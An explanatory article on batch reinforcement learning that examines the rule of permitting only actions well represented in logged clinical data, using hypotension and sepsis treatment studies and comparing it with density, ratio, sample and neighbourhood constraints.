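# Allowing only actions that logged data support as a soft safety constraint in batch reinforcement learning

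## Learning a policy from recorded decisions

Batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, computes a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, with no new trials. The record may hold a hospital's treatment charts, a website's logs or a robot's movements. Researchers use the method where experiments would be expensive or dangerous, and medicine is the standard case. The main difficulty is that a record shows only what followed the decisions people actually made. One simple precaution is to forbid the rule any action that those people rarely chose in the same situation. Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) took this precaution in *POPCORN* when they studied low blood pressure in intensive care. They wanted steadier estimates of how well a treatment rule would perform, and said the precaution also gives "a soft notion"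 of safety.

### The treatment of low blood pressure as a decision problem

Acute hypotension is a sudden, life-threatening fall in blood pressure. Clinicians treat it mainly with a fluid bolus, which is a quick infusion of fluid into a vein, and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. How much of each to give, and when, remains unsettled. In *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) studied the form caused by infection. They found two randomised trials of starting vasopressors before the fluids were complete, and neither showed a difference in its main outcome. When trials leave such questions unanswered, the varied treatment decisions of thousands of clinicians are a tempting source of evidence.

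Futoma and colleagues used 10,142 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at one Boston hospital. All patients were adults with at least three low readings (under 65 mmHg) of mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. The researchers divided the first 72 hours of each stay into one-hour windows, which gives at most 71 decisions per patient. *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL* (Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2020) used a cohort of the same size, drawn from the same database by nearly the same criteria.

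The *state* $s$ is the summary of the patient at the start of an hour. In POPCORN it is based on nine measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate, urine output and lactate. In SODA-RL it is a list of 89 numbers that also covers recent treatment. Most methods assume that the next state depends only on the present state and the action (the Markov assumption). The learned policy depends heavily on how researchers build this summary. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and computed a treatment policy. They then repeated the clustering from other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

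The *action* $a$ is what the clinician gives in that hour. Four fluid levels (none, then three ranges between 200 and 2,000 mL) combine with five vasopressor levels to make 20 actions. Patients received neither treatment in roughly 85% of the recorded hours, so the other 19 actions each make up less than 1% of the record on average. An action that is rare overall can still be common in particular states, as a high vasopressor dose may be among patients whose blood pressure has collapsed.

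The *reward* $r$ is a score for what happens next. Here it is 1 if the next pressure reading is 65 mmHg or higher, and it falls towards 0 in straight-line segments as the pressure drops to about 30. Patients who pass enough urine lose less for a moderately low reading. The target and the scoring rule are both choices. A target of 65 is the usual default, but the 2026 sepsis guidelines now give a range of 60–65 mmHg for patients aged 65 and over, according to *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation*. Gottesman and colleagues instead used a single reward for survival at the end of the record.

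A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Futoma and colleagues use in SODA-RL, a reward 71 hours away counts about half as much as an immediate one. A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its *return* $R$ is the discounted sum of the rewards. A patient with full reward in all 71 hours would have a return of a little over 50. The average return in their 3,142 test stays was 37.90. Most of the gap must come from short stays, because the average hourly reward was 0.978. A patient who recovers and leaves on the second day therefore scores lower than one who stays for three days, so these values should be read as a measure of blood-pressure control and little else.

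A *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. Its *value* in a state is the return to expect from following it from there on, and its *action value* is the same quantity when the first action is fixed in advance:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big].$$

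Anyone who had accurate action values for the best possible policy could treat well by picking the highest-valued action every hour. A widely used way to estimate them is Q-learning, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full. The algorithm goes through recorded steps, each made up of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the *Bellman target*

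$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Suppose a patient's pressure is 58, a clinician starts a low vasopressor dose, and an hour later the pressure is 66. The reward is 1. If the highest of the 20 current estimates for the new state is 40, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 40 = 40.6$. If the estimate for a low dose in the old state was 38, the update raises it. Only the 1 in the target is measured, while the other 39.6 is the algorithm's discounted estimate for the new state. The algorithm will then use the revised estimate for the old state to compute the target for the hour before. It also takes the maximum over all 20 actions, including any that no clinician ever gave to such a patient.

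Of the two hypotension papers, POPCORN runs this kind of calculation inside a fitted model of the patient instead of applying the update directly to the record. SODA-RL trains its policies without rewards and uses rewards only to score the finished policies.

### Why the record has to be enough

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tends to correct an overrated action by trying it, collecting a poor reward and lowering its estimate. Nobody can do this with patients. Levine and colleagues rule out treating anyone with a half-trained policy, and they expect clinicians to hesitate to use even a finished one. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave safety and ethics as the reasons work of this kind relies on historical data. They computed their policy from records of 29,765 hospital stays and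 kept another 6,805 for testing.

With a fixed record, a researcher could train a model to copy the clinicians. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this behaviour cloning and notes that it assumes an expert produced the data. To do better than the clinicians, a policy must sometimes depart from what they did, and the researcher then faces the counterfactual question of what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. The record doesn't show this directly, but it may provide indirect evidence if other clinicians gave that treatment to similar patients.

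A learned policy can be bizarre when it chooses actions that nobody took in the recorded data. Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on their sepsis data and got policies that tended towards minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included no comparable patients who went untreated, so nothing lowered the estimated value of withholding treatment.

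The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b$, is the policy that produced the record. In a hospital, it is the combined habits of the clinicians on duty. Those habits were not recorded as probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them, usually from what clinicians did for similar patients. The *learned policy*, $\pi$, is the policy that the algorithm computes.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Before anyone acts on a learned policy, they will want to know its value, but the only data come from patients whom clinicians treated under $\pi_b$. Estimating the value of one policy from data collected under another is called *off-policy evaluation*. The classical approach reweights the recorded data to resemble the data the learned policy would have produced.

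The weights come from a convenient cancellation. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product with three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the patient's chance of moving from each state to the next. Divide a trajectory's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_b$, and everything that concerns the patient's body cancels. What is left is the *importance weight* of trajectory $n$:

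$$w_n = \prod_{t=1}^{T_n} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Take a two-hour stay whose recorded actions had probabilities 0.30 and 0.25 under the clinicians' habits:

- If the learned policy gives those actions 0.60 and 0.50, then $w = \frac{0.60}{0.30} \times \frac{0.50}{0.25} = 4$, and the stay counts four times.
- If it gives the second action 0, then $w = 0$, and the stay drops out.

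The average of $w_n R_n$ over all trajectories is an unbiased estimate of the learned policy's value, provided that $\pi_b$ is known and the assumptions below hold. Both hypotension papers use a variant that handles each hour separately and divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \frac{\sum_n w_{nt}\, r_{nt}}{\sum_n w_{nt}},$$

where $w_{nt}$ multiplies the ratios only up to hour $t$. The division introduces some bias and usually makes the estimate much less erratic.

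Weights of very different sizes make any such estimate fragile, because a few patients then decide the answer. The *effective sample size* measures how far this has gone. Futoma and colleagues compute it in POPCORN by the standard approximation

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_n w_n\big)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

With four trajectories:

- weights 1, 1, 1, 1 give $16/4 = 4$, so all four count;
- weights 10, 1, 1, 1 give $169/103 \approx 1.6$, so the record is worth fewer than two.

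A thousand recorded stays with an effective sample size of 5 provide about as much information about the learned policy as treating five patients under it would. Values this low do occur. In a test set of 3,855 sepsis patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 had a weight above zero under their learned policy, and the effective sample size can't exceed that count.

### Two assumptions

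All of this rests on two conditions, and they differ in how far anyone can check them.

The first is *overlap*, which requires that any action the learned policy may take in a state is one the behaviour policy also takes there. Mathematically, $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$ requires $\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$. In practice, a probability barely above zero is little help, because clinicians must have taken the action often enough to leave usable data. A failure of overlap can be easy to miss. If no clinician ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, no trajectory in the record contains it, so the formula never divides by zero and gives an ordinary-looking estimate that omits the dose's effects. However, a researcher with a decent estimate of $\pi_b$ can look for such gaps and change the learned policy to avoid them.

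The second condition, *no hidden confounding*, is that there are no unrecorded causes of both treatment and outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) words this as a requirement that the recorded action depend only on the recorded context and possibly on independent randomness. In a hospital, the data must contain everything clinicians relied on that also bears on the patient's outcome. Suppose a doctor gives a large vasopressor dose because a patient looks grey, but the chart doesn't record the patient's appearance. Patients who got large doses will then have died more often than apparently identical patients who did not, and the drug will look harmful even if it helped.

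Among the non-randomised studies that Hamadtalla and colleagues reviewed, four found lower mortality with earlier vasopressors, one found higher mortality and three found no association. The reviewers think such conflicts plausibly arise because the sickest patients get vasopressors soonest.

The same worry applies to recent reinforcement learning work. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined a 2025 study that used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. The data lacked antibiotic treatment, bacterial culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. By the study's own sensitivity measure, an unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin use and the outcome by 46% each could explain the whole projected benefit.

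No statistical test on recorded data can establish that the data include every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the disease. They also point out that a confounder recorded in the chart can be lost when researchers compress the chart into a state. In SODA-RL, Futoma and colleagues concede that their 89-number state probably doesn't summarize enough for a clinician to act on.

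Overlap is the condition that a designer can impose, using the *support restriction*. Under this rule, the learned policy gives zero probability to any action whose estimated behaviour-policy probability in that state is below a threshold (3% in the POPCORN hypotension study), and the probabilities of the remaining actions are scaled up to sum to one. It remains to explain why removing rare actions should improve the estimates, what, if anything, the rule guarantees for the patient, and what is lost when the rare action was the right one.

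## Which actions the rule permits

The support restriction edits a learned policy one state at a time. In symbols, dropping the rare actions and rescaling the rest gives

$$\pi_{\tau}(a \mid s) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\pi_b(a \mid s) \ge \tau]\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \mathbb{1}[\pi_b(a' \mid s) \ge \tau]\;\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the probability threshold, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

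Suppose clinicians give five treatments, A to E, to a certain kind of patient with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, and the learned policy leans towards the rarer ones:

| Treatment | Clinicians | Learned policy | After the rule, τ = 0.03 | After the rule, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
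| D | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3%, the rule removes only treatment E and redistributes its probability among the other treatments in proportion to the probabilities the policy already gave them. The rule uses the clinicians' probabilities only to check whether each treatment meets the threshold. Clinicians gave D to 3% of these patients, but the edited policy gives it to 20%, and the rule would not change a policy that gave D to everyone.

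D is exactly at the 3% threshold, so it stays only if the rule requires "at least" 3% rather than "more than" 3%. POPCORN prohibits actions below 3%, so it permits D. The equation in SODA-RL requires more than the threshold, but the paper's description of its experiments requires an action to have been taken in at least 1, 3 or 5 of the 100 most similar recorded states. Ties with the threshold are common with 100 neighbours because every estimated probability is a whole percentage.

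In POPCORN, when a patient received a treatment that none of the 100 neighbours received, the researchers reset its estimated probability to 3% to avoid dividing by zero in the importance weight. The threshold is also 3%, so if the rule uses these reset estimates, it permits that treatment but rejects one that a single neighbour received. The researchers report that such cases were rare.

In some states, it's possible that no action meets the threshold. This can't happen with 20 actions and a 3% threshold, because the most common action must have a probability of at least 5%, but it could happen with 50 actions. A designer can then permit the most common action, copy the clinicians' probabilities in that state, or have the system make no recommendation. In a hospital, making no recommendation seems the most sensible, since there is no common practice to fall back on.

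A more likely failure is that the learned policy puts all its probability on forbidden actions, which makes the denominator zero and the formula undefined. This happens to any policy that always picks the highest-valued action, whenever that action is rare in the logged data. The remedy is to pick the highest-valued permitted action instead.

The number of actions the rule forbids varies by state. In SODA-RL, Futoma and colleagues show a 79-year-old patient two hours into intensive care for whom the rule permitted 14 of the 20 actions. They also trained policies without the rule, but discarded most of them because their value estimates were too unreliable. The two they kept put more than 1% probability on a forbidden action about 29,000 times on average.

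### How the rule came to stand for safety

Epidemiologists use a stricter version of overlap called *positivity*, which requires every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* lists it among the standard assumptions for estimating a treatment's effect. Randomised trials satisfy positivity by design, but hospital records often don't. The support restriction removes the need to estimate a treatment's effect on kinds of patient who never received it.

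An early medical use was the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. After critics questioned its safety, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they had designed it with patient safety in mind, for example by letting it choose only among decisions that clinicians made relatively often. As evidence, they reported that in 513 of the model's 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment that the system suggested.

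The cut-off can't have been 5%, because in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the suggested treatment had gone to 5% of patients or fewer. Komorowski and colleagues describe the excluded actions as those with rare or unseen *transitions* (moves from one state to the next), which sounds more like a minimum number of cases than a minimum probability.

In SODA-RL, Futoma and colleagues called their operation "safe" and explicitly defined a dangerous action as one that is unknown or rarely performed. They gave two reasons. Clinicians mostly choose among reasonable options, so they probably have a good reason when they avoid one. Even if they don't, the data can't show what an untried treatment would do. These reasons, one medical and one statistical, don't always favour the same threshold.

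POPCORN makes the more modest claim of a "soft" notion of safety. "Soft" describes the safety claim, since the constraint itself is hard and gives every forbidden action probability zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses "hard" in this sense for a closely related rule, the discrete form of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ).

### Percentages, ratios and counts

Discrete BCQ compares each action with the most common one instead of with a fixed percentage. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced it as a simpler form of BCQ for problems with a short list of actions. If $G(a \mid s)$ is the estimated behaviour policy, the learned policy picks

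$$\hat{\pi}(s) = \arg\max_{a \,:\, G(a \mid s) \,\ge\, \tau \max_{a'} G(a' \mid s)} Q(s,a).$$

At $\tau = 0$ the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at $\tau = 1$ it imitates the most common action. *Learning RL-Policies for Joint Beamforming Without Exploration* (2023), which applies the method to radio antennas, writes the rule with a strict inequality. Taken literally, this version forbids every action at $\tau = 1$, because the rule divides each action's frequency by that of the most common action, and this ratio can't exceed 1.

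With the five treatments above and a relative threshold of 0.3, the cut-off is $0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.18$, so only A and B pass. The cut-off rises as more clinicians choose the same treatment. A treatment that 10% of them use fails if the other 90% all choose one alternative, but passes easily if the other 90% split evenly over nine alternatives.

The relative rule always permits at least one action in each state, but it can be very strict when one action dominates. In the hypotension record overall, clinicians withheld treatment 85% of the time. In a state with that same rate, a relative threshold of 0.3 gives a cut-off of about 26%. The other 19 actions share the remaining 15%, so the policy could only withhold treatment. Matching POPCORN's 3% cut-off there would require a relative threshold of about 0.035.

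Neither version takes account of how many cases lie behind a percentage. If clinicians gave a treatment in 2% of 10,000 similar recorded hours, the record contains 200 outcomes for it. If they gave it in 5% of 40 hours, the record contains two. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard error of an estimated action value as

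$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N_s\,\pi_b(a \mid s)}},$$

where $N_s$ is the number of times the state occurs in the record and $\sigma$ is the spread of the returns. The product under the root is the count of cases. The error is therefore $0.07\sigma$ with 200 cases and $0.71\sigma$ with two, yet a 3% threshold forbids the treatment with 200 cases and permits the one with two. The formula assumes independent returns, and successive hours from one patient are not independent, so both errors are probably larger in practice.

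A designer can threshold the count itself, as some methods for safe policy improvement do, or the *joint frequency*, which is the share of the whole record made up of that action in that state. Suppose that the record covers a million hours and the most common action has a probability of 60% in both states:

| What the rule thresholds | Example cut-off | Given in 200 of 10,000 hours | Given in 2 of 40 hours |
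|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the state | 3% | 2%, forbidden | 5%, permitted |
| Probability relative to the most common action | 0.05 | 0.033, forbidden | 0.083, permitted |
| Count | 20 | 200, permitted | 2, forbidden |
| Joint frequency | 0.002% | 0.02%, permitted | 0.0002%, forbidden |

In a fixed record, the joint frequency is the count divided by the total, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. The two differ when the record grows. Ten times as much data from the same hospitals would bring the second treatment to about 20 cases, enough to pass the count threshold, but its joint frequency would stay the same. Either kind of threshold can also forbid every action in a rarely visited state. In a state with only 15 recorded hours, a count threshold of 20 forbids even a treatment that every clinician gave.

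Counts are a better guide than percentages to how precisely a treatment's value can be estimated from the data. Percentages are still useful because clinicians passed over the first treatment 98% of the time and may have had a good reason. The importance weights used to score a policy also depend on the treatment's probability, regardless of the count. A designer can require a minimum for both.

Futoma and colleagues partly avoided the choice by estimating every probability from exactly 100 neighbours, so a 3% threshold was also a threshold of three cases. Three cases are very few, and by the formula above the standard error would be $0.58\sigma$.

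### Restricting the Bellman target as well

The list of permitted actions can enter the algorithm in two places. It can limit what the finished policy does, and it can limit the maximum in the Bellman target during learning:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, \pi_b(a' \mid s') \ge \tau} Q(s', a').$$

Using it only in the finished policy leaves a subtle error. Suppose that a clinician can choose treatment A or B, both permitted, and the reward is 1 either way. A leads to a state where the highest estimate is 40, but it belongs to a treatment that no clinician gave there, and the best permitted treatment is worth 30. B leads to a state where the best treatment is permitted and worth 36. With $\gamma = 0.99$:

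- The unrestricted target is 40.6 for A and 36.6 for B, so the policy chooses A. It then can't use the treatment that made A look good, and ends up with 30.7.
- The restricted target is 30.7 for A and 36.6 for B, so the policy chooses B.

If the list is used only in the target, the estimates for permitted actions are free of this error, but the final policy may still pick a forbidden action whose estimate was never corrected by a recorded outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that discrete BCQ restricts the actions in both the target and the final policy.

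SODA-RL has no Bellman target to which the rule could apply. In POPCORN, Futoma and colleagues describe the rule as a restriction on the policy that planning produces, and their planning equations take the maximum over all actions. The values computed in planning may therefore depend on later treatments that the final policy can't give. This could make the policy worse than necessary, but it shouldn't distort the policy's estimated value, because the researchers compute that value for the restricted policy.

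### Rules that hold a policy close to the record

Many methods in batch reinforcement learning keep a policy near the data in other ways, and their effects can be quite different. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by what they restrict. Its *support constraint* permits only actions with $\pi_b(a \mid s) > \epsilon$ in the Bellman target, which is the rule above with a strict inequality.

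A *density constraint* requires the learned policy's probabilities to stay close to the behaviour policy's:

$$D(\pi, \pi_b) \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. One such measure is *total variation*, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set into the other. Another is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which grows quickly when a policy often takes actions that are rare in the record.

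Mao and colleagues prove that a density constraint puts a ceiling on performance. If total variation is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or the KL divergence in either direction is at most $2\epsilon$, then

$$\eta(\pi) \le \eta(\pi_b) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is a policy's average return and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. The proof starts from an exact formula for the gap between the two policies' returns: in each state, multiply the difference in each action's probability by that action's value, add these up, average over the states that the behaviour policy visits and divide by $1-\gamma$. No action value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the absolute differences in probability sum to twice the total variation. Putting these together gives the bound for total variation, and a standard inequality (Pinsker's) extends it to the KL divergence.

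The upper bound is very loose for long horizons. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is $20{,}000\sqrt{\epsilon}$, while no policy's return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the total variation is below 0.005. It doesn't establish that density constraints reduce returns much in practice.

Suppose clinicians make a single decision for each patient, giving a good drug to 5% of patients and a useless one to the rest. The reward is 1 for the good drug and 0 for the other, so the clinicians' average reward is 0.05. Under a total-variation limit of 0.10, the learned policy can give the good drug to at most 15% of patients, for an average reward of at most 0.15. A KL limit of 0.10 allows about 17%. A support threshold of 3% permits both drugs, so the policy can give the good one to every patient and earn an average reward of 1.

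Loosening the limit doesn't help much. Giving the good drug to everyone requires a total variation limit of at least 0.95, which would also let the policy give 95% of patients a drug that nobody had tried. A limit on KL divergence from the behaviour policy does exclude untried drugs, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that uses them. But that limit would have to be at least $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ to allow giving everyone the good drug.

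All of this assumes that the drug is good. If it only looked good because a few patients were lucky, the support rule would let the policy give a useless drug to everyone, while the density constraint would cap its use at 15%. The proof by Mao and colleagues shows that a density constraint limits both how much better and how much worse than the clinicians the policy can perform, whereas the support rule doesn't limit how much worse it can perform.

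Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the two kinds of constraint on one scale. In each state their ideal policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\;\pi_b(a \mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the policy favours high values and $\lambda$ how strongly it follows the record. Take the same two drugs, with $\alpha = 0.5$:

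- At $\lambda = 0$ the behaviour probabilities drop out, and the good drug gets 88%. This is the support constraint.
- At $\lambda = \alpha$ the good drug gets 28%. This is the KL constraint.
- At $\lambda = 2\alpha$ it gets 2%, less than clinicians gave it.

With larger values of $\lambda$ the policy approaches pure imitation of common actions.

Their support constraint has no threshold, so an action that clinicians took once in 10,000 cases counts as fully supported. The algorithm of Han and colleagues adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the average logarithm of the behaviour probability above a floor. This average is a weak safeguard for any one patient, because with a floor of $\ln 0.05$, a policy could choose an action of probability 0.003 in half of the states if it chose one of probability 0.85 in the other half.

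Sarafian and colleagues propose a limit, called the *reroute* constraint, on the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give each action. In one of their tests, each action's new probability had to be between 0.5 and 1.5 times its old one. Suppose C is the best of the five treatments, followed by B, A, D and E. The best policy within those limits gives A, B, C, D and E with probabilities 0.45, 0.375, 0.15, 0.015 and 0.01. The support rule would allow a policy that gives C to everyone.

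The cap exists because, in their analysis, error in the estimated improvement grows with $(\pi_b - \pi)^2/\pi_b$. For C, this term is 0.025 under the cap and 8.1 if everyone gets C. A support threshold of 3% only keeps the term below $1/0.03 \approx 33$. But the reroute constraint never removes an action entirely, so half of the patients who used to get E would still get it, even if E looked harmful.

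A *sample constraint* limits the Bellman target to actions that appear in the data for a given state. When states repeat, it is looser than the support restriction, because its count threshold of one permits any treatment that a clinician gave even once. It is much tighter when states are so detailed that none repeats, because each state has only one recorded action. Mao and colleagues regard such methods as good at avoiding extrapolation error but too conservative when near-optimal actions are scarce in the data.

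They propose a *neighbourhood constraint*, which permits any action within a distance $\epsilon$ of a recorded one. If the recorded doses are 0.10 and 0.30, an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 permits doses from 0.07 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.33. The researcher doesn't have to estimate the behaviour policy, but does need a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for doses but not for a choice between a drug and an operation.

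The radius in the full method is $\epsilon \exp(-\alpha A(s,a))$, where the *advantage* $A$ is how much better the recorded action is than the policy's average in that state, and $\alpha$ here sets how strongly the radius responds to it. With $\alpha = 1$, a recorded action with an advantage of $-1$ gets a radius of $2.7\epsilon$, and one with an advantage of $+1$ gets $0.37\epsilon$. This lets the policy search widely around poor actions and keeps it close to good ones. That is reasonable for a simulated robot, but in a hospital it would allow the largest departures from the treatments that seemed to work worst, which is hard to reconcile with any notion of safety based on clinicians' habits.

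### What the benchmark comparison shows

Mao and colleagues compared these families on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated robots. The locomotion total covers 15 datasets, and the AntMaze total covers six datasets in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Each dataset's score is normalised so that 100 is roughly expert performance. ANQ is their neighbourhood method. The table leaves out three of the ten methods they tested.

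| Method | Constraint | Locomotion total | AntMaze total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 1194.5 | 441.6 |
| SPOT | Support | 1139.9 | 359.6 |
| IQL | Sample | 1033.1 | 392.4 |
| TD3BC | Density | 1013.2 | 120.2 |
| CQL | Density | 1010.2 | 218.0 |
| BCQ | Support | 968.0 | 142.8 |
| BEAR | Support | 581.7 | 142.0 |

The neighbourhood method ranked first on both totals. It also generally performed best when the researchers mixed expert data with random behaviour or removed part of the AntMaze data, and its lead grew as the data got worse or scarcer.

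The three support methods' scores differed widely. SPOT scored nearly twice as high as BEAR on locomotion and two and a half times as high as BCQ on AntMaze. How well a method carries out its constraint evidently matters more than the type of constraint. Mao and colleagues attribute the weakness of support methods to the difficulty of modelling the behaviour policy when actions are continuous and form several clusters. Modelling it is easier with 20 dose combinations, because a researcher can count how often each was chosen. None of the datasets is medical, so the ranking may not carry over to hospital records.

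### Support for continuous actions

When a dose can take any value, each exact dose has zero probability, so a 3% threshold can't be applied. The rule has to use *density*, which is probability per unit of dose. A density threshold depends on the unit, so its number changes when doses are measured in micrograms instead of milligrams. The original BCQ avoided densities by drawing candidate actions from a model of the logged data, shifting each slightly and choosing the one with the highest estimated value.

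Newer methods use *flow models*, which learn a smooth transformation from simple random noise to realistic actions. In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) tested several models on artificial data with four separate clusters of actions. A single bell curve peaked in the middle, where there were almost no actions. This is like averaging four sensible drug doses into one that no doctor gives. The flow model reproduced the clusters and estimated the density of actions well.

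Chae and colleagues use that density $\hat{\beta}$ to lower the estimated value of poorly supported actions, with a weight of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \hat{\beta}(a \mid s)/\epsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero at or above the density threshold, half strength at half the threshold and full strength at zero density, so it acts as a support restriction with a gradual boundary. The method combines it with a closeness penalty on the policy, which does badly alone when good actions are rare. A weak closeness penalty lets the policy drift towards unrecorded actions with inflated values, while a strong one makes it copy the mediocre actions that make up most of the data.

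*LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) builds the restriction into the way the policy produces actions. It first trains a flow model as a *decoder*, which turns any point in a simple region, such as a ball, into an action like those in the record. The policy then chooses a point in the region instead of an action. If the decoder is accurate, every point in the region decodes to a supported action. Two earlier methods, DSRL and ReFORM, work the same way.

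Restricting a policy to supported actions was not enough in a small navigation task, where the policy got stuck at a wall because it had settled on a false peak in the estimated values. It reached its target once the researchers also rewarded *entropy*, meaning variety in its actions. With this addition, LASER achieved the best overall results among the methods they compared on 40 simulated robot tasks.

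These methods guard against unrecorded actions much more than against rare ones. In LASER, the policy may concentrate on a small part of the region that decodes to actions clinicians rarely take. Chae and colleagues use two thresholds, one of which is the lowest density of any action in the data and therefore penalizes no recorded action. POPCORN bases its claim to a soft notion of safety on prohibiting both rare and unknown actions, so the claim covers only some of the actions these methods permit.

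## Why the rule limits extrapolation error

Unrecorded actions and rare ones both have unreliable value estimates, but for different reasons. If clinicians never gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, no recorded outcome bears directly on its value for them. An algorithm that keeps its estimates in a table never changes that entry from its starting value. If rewards are positive and the table starts at zero, the learned policy never picks the treatment, and if the table starts at a very high number, the policy always picks it. A neural network computes a value for any input, but its value for an unrecorded treatment depends on how it extends patterns from other treatments and other patients, and more records of the usual treatments may not correct it.

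A rare action does have some recorded outcomes. Their average is a fair estimate but a noisy one, and it improves with more data.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), who introduced BCQ in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trace extrapolation error to both of these causes and add a third. A network fits most closely where the data are most plentiful, so it can be inaccurate for the actions the learned policy favours even when the record includes them.

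### The maximum picks out the overestimates

Noisy estimates do more harm when an algorithm picks the highest of many, because the highest is usually an overestimate and the errors don't cancel out.

Suppose that 538 similar patients each needed one treatment decision:

- 500 received a common treatment with a true survival rate of 60%.
- The other 38 received one of 19 rare treatments, two patients each. The true survival rate is 50% for all 19.

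Both patients on a given rare treatment survive with probability 0.25. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 19 is

$$1 - 0.75^{19} \approx 99.6\%.$$

The observed survival rate for the common treatment will be close to 60%, with a standard error of about 2 points. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest observed rate will therefore almost always pick a rare one. It will estimate 100% survival for that treatment, but the true rate is 50%, which is worse than the clinicians were already achieving.

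A probability threshold of 3% prevents this. Clinicians gave each rare treatment to 2 of 538 patients, or 0.4%, so the rule forbids all 19 and the policy gives everyone the common treatment. The protection weakens as the rare treatments become less rare, because they pass the threshold before their estimates are good:

| Patients per rare treatment | Share of all patients | Chance that at least one rare treatment shows more than 60% survival | Rule at τ = 3% |
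|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 99.6% | forbids all 19 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 97% | forbids all 19 |
| 100 | 4.2% | 29% | permits all 19 |

In the last row, the learner can still choose the wrong treatment, but the estimate would be less misleading. If a rare treatment with 100 patients looks best, its observed survival rate will probably be just above 60%, not 100%.

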